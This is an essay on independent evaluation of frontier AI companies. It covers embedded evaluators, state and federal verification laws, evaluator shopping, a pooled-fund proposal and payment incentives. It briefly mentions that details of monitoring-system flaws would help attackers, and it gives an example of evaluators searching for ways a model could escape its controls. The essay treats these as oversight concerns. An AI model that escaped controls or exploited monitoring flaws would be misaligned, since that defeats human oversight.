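A permanent team is much better placed to find rare or temporary failures than a visiting one. If a monitoring system fails for two weeks during the year, a single three-week visit has only about a 10% chance of overlapping with the failure. Evaluators who stay all year could also watch how the company responds to near misses and check later whether its repairs still work. American regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and permanent examiners at the largest banks.

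Evaluators who eat lunch with the same engineers every day may become reluctant to embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings. The drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn how the company's systems work.

They also propose written terms, agreed before the assessment starts:

- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar work, and the company must explain any refusal.
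- Evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and keep editorial control of their reports.
- The company promises not to sue them for work within the agreed scope.
- A detailed public report appears at least every three months, and the company says which recommendations it will follow.
- Serious concerns that the company leaves unresolved go to its board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

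Amodei accepts that companies should still be able to redact security, legal and commercial information, but should not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The hard cases will be findings that are both unfavourable and sensitive. For example, details of a serious flaw in a monitoring system would also be useful to an attacker.

These terms would make it much harder to suppress a report, but under a voluntary arrangement the company still chooses its evaluators and decides whether to renew their access. Even an evaluator with full editorial control may write cautiously if the company can invite somebody else next year.

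### What the rules require

Since the spring of 2026, several American states have passed laws on independent evaluation, and Congress is considering more. The table covers these measures and two sets of voluntary rules for companies or evaluators. The American entries draw on Kalkar and colleagues, and the others on Charnock and colleagues. "Probably" marks cases where a rule seems to leave the question to the ordinary market.

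| Rule | What it does | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | State approves independent verification organisations, with approvals due by 2028; no company has to use one | The company, if it wants an evaluation | Probably the company |
| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Probably the company | Probably the company |
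| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large developers of the most advanced AI must have a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The developer | Probably the developer |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress July 2026 | Very large developers would need an assessment by a licensed body every six months | Probably the developer, from the licensed bodies | Probably the developer |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign must ensure that qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models | The developer | Probably the developer |
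| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, including its AEF-1 standard | Sets minimum conditions for credible outside evaluations | Company and evaluator, by agreement | No fixed payer, but pay should not depend on findings |

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a body that a government has licensed or designated to check AI systems against set criteria. California's system is optional for AI companies. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five IVOs, and a company that passes an IVO's check can use the result as supporting evidence if somebody sues it.

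Illinois has the firmest requirement for outside audits of AI developers. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the AI companies, but the law requires each developer to hire its own. An auditor that owns no shares in the developer and does no other business with it may still want its contract renewed. The audit also checks compliance with the law, which requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A developer could therefore pass by following a framework that omits a danger that later causes harm.

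AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. The forum's conditions for embedded assessments include editorial control for the evaluator, disclosure of conflicts and no significant commercial ties to the company. An evaluator can cite these conditions when a company asks for too much control, but the company can still choose an evaluator who doesn't cite them.

Two federal drafts would affect rare outcomes more directly. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released for discussion in June 2026, would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This might encourage evaluators to take on dangerous subjects, but it would also protect one who carelessly missed a catastrophic flaw. A draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress would allow the government to act only if an evaluation found an "imminent" catastrophic risk. Good evidence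 of a 1% risk would probably not meet that test.

### The argument over licensed verification

Legislators may know which disasters they want to prevent, but they change laws slowly, and few can judge a test of a new model. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments should set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. The nonprofit Fathom has a similar proposal for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Competition would give the private bodies a reason to invent better tests, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed. AI companies would volunteer for certification because it would protect them from some lawsuits. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that technical experts could establish the facts separately from the political decisions about what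 to do with them.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl replies that government-approved IVOs would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies. Government approval of those agencies did not stop banks from shopping for ratings, and the penalties for inaccurate ratings came late and never threatened the agencies' survival. He expects IVOs to meet the government's minimum standard and otherwise compete on speed and price.

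Scholl doubts that reputation would prevent this. Enron's accountants, Arthur Andersen, lost their customers, but governments have since avoided destroying other large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of only $745,000. Buyers may not demand strict evaluations either, because an AI disaster could mostly harm people who never bought the product.

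Legal protection could make the problem worse. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion in damages, and certification would halve that amount. The certificate then saves the developer $50 million a year on average, whichever independent verification organization (IVO) issues it. A developer that cares only about the protection will choose the IVO most likely to grant it.

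Scholl's comparison is convincing about who should choose the evaluator, but it leaves out the many near misses in AI. A regulator could compare these near misses with what each IVO had reported, and withdraw a licence without waiting for a catastrophe. This would require companies to report incidents reliably and a government willing to close an evaluator when there were only three or four others. The history of accounting gives little reason to expect governments to do that.

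Scholl also argues that assigning evaluators at random would prevent shopping but destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. This seems too strong, because evaluators could still compete if a public body gave more work to those who did it well. They would then be competing for that body's approval instead of the developers'.

### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues published a detailed version of that idea in November 2026. AI companies would have to pay fees into a fund in advance, with higher fees for models likely to need more work. An oversight body would decide which IVOs were qualified. A separately governed administrator would then choose a qualified IVO for each evaluation and pay it from the fund. Neither AI companies nor IVOs could help govern the administrator.

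An IVO would bid for a job by submitting a plan stating the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence it needs. The administrator would first reject technically inadequate plans, and compare prices only among the rest. When several IVOs qualified, it could rotate the work or choose competitively, taking account of independent reviews of their past evaluations. A company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, but could not pick a friendlier one.

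The scheme has precedents. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 towards the government's review of their products, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, shows the weakness of a voluntary version. A trust pays the board and holds its members' contracts, but Meta set up the trust with $130 million and the board still depends on Meta for more. An AI company could likewise fund evaluators generously, then stop when it became inconvenient.

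Like the Gujarat reform, the fund would stop the inspected firm from choosing and paying its own evaluator. Gujarat assigned auditors at random, but AI evaluations vary in the skills they need, so the fund's administrator would have to use judgement. Companies would probably try to influence that judgement, perhaps by arguing that only evaluators they already know have enough expertise. Published selection rules and fixed terms for the people who oversee assignments would help. Most of the necessary institutions don't exist yet, and legislatures would have to create them. Some of the proposal's authors also work for Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company that might benefit from such a fund.

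A company could still withhold evidence. Under the proposal, an arbitrator would make binding decisions on access, and an IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This resembles the check in Backus and Little's model, where experts can safely admit ignorance if someone else confirms that the question had no answer. An evaluator paid only for a clear pass or fail would be tempted to guess, usually in favor of a pass.

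### Why not pay for failures?

Kalkar and colleagues propose paying IVOs for reaching agreed stages, such as collecting the data or delivering the final assessment. The IVOs would have to be suitably qualified and follow the approved plan, or explain any changes. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not pay more for convenient ones.

They oppose extra pay for favourable results, for reasons familiar from the rating agencies. They also oppose paying evaluators more for finding more failures, because they want evaluators to have no stake in the answer. Even an honest person with a stake may notice evidence on one side more readily, or interpret an unclear result in whichever way pays more. Forensic scientists have had to develop safeguards against the same kind of bias.

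Paying evaluators for each failure they find would also be a poor way to uncover rare dangers, because looking for minor mistakes would pay far more. Suppose an evaluator earns $5,000 for each confirmed failure. A month spent coaxing a model into minor mistakes might produce 40 of them and earn $200,000. A month spent looking for a way the model could escape its controls might have a 5% chance of finding one, for expected pay of $250.

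The fund could pay more for serious failures, but it would have to pay at least $4 million for a catastrophic one to make the second month equally attractive. An evaluator with an ambiguous result could then earn $4 million by calling it catastrophic. Companies would dispute every such finding, and the public would soon discount them.

Payment by stages avoids these problems, but it does not reward anyone for thinking of a danger that the plan omits. An IVO that notices something odd on the last day can write a short note or ask for another month, but if it asks often, it may get a reputation for expensive requests. The fund would include a reserve for retesting and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. The reserve would pay for following up an odd result, but only if someone is curious enough to report it.

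### Rewarding the search for rare dangers

One solution is to pay evaluators for a set amount of testing. An administrator who wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could ask for bids on the 30,000 runs this takes, and pay the same whether or not the evaluator finds a failure. This works only for dangers that somebody can turn into a repeatable test, and only if the runs resemble the conditions in which the model will be used.

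Examiners could also test evaluators of AI models with planted flaws, like those in a test portfolio for rating agencies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest adding simulated cases to evaluators' routine work and, where feasible, not telling them which cases are simulated. They propose this to check competence, but the results could also affect which evaluators get more work. Because the examiners know the right answers, they could penalise false alarms as well as missed flaws, which is impossible when nobody knows how many real flaws a model has.

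Tests with planted flaws could quickly produce a useful record of evaluators' performance. Suppose careful evaluators find 80% of the flaws and careless ones find 30%. If each evaluator takes 20 independent tests and must find the flaw in at least 12, about 99% of the careful evaluators will pass and only about 0.5% of the careless ones. An organisation that judged evaluators only by disasters could wait decades for evidence that clear.

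Evaluators could also state a probability that each case contained a serious flaw and be ranked partly by their log scores. But if the ranking became a winner-take-all contest, they would again have reason to gamble in their forecasts, so it would be safer to give work to everyone above a certain standard.

Testing evaluators with planted flaws doesn't help with dangers that nobody has imagined, and evaluators who train for those tests might get worse at noticing anything else. To find such dangers, somebody has to pay capable people to explore without requiring them to promise a result. Researchers with long grants could do some of this, as could permanent embedded teams if their contracts set aside time for it. Donors are well placed to fund the work because they don't need to justify it by the number of problems found that year.

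The pooled fund might take attention away from rare dangers if it covered too much. Kalkar and colleagues think that current laws focus too narrowly on catastrophe, and want IVOs to also examine everyday harms in places such as schools and workplaces. They have a good case, since those harms are already happening and affect many people. But everyday harms are easier to measure, so an administrator with one budget could more easily show results by studying them. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, the fund should give the search for rare dangers its own budget and staff, and should not judge the staff by how many harms they find.
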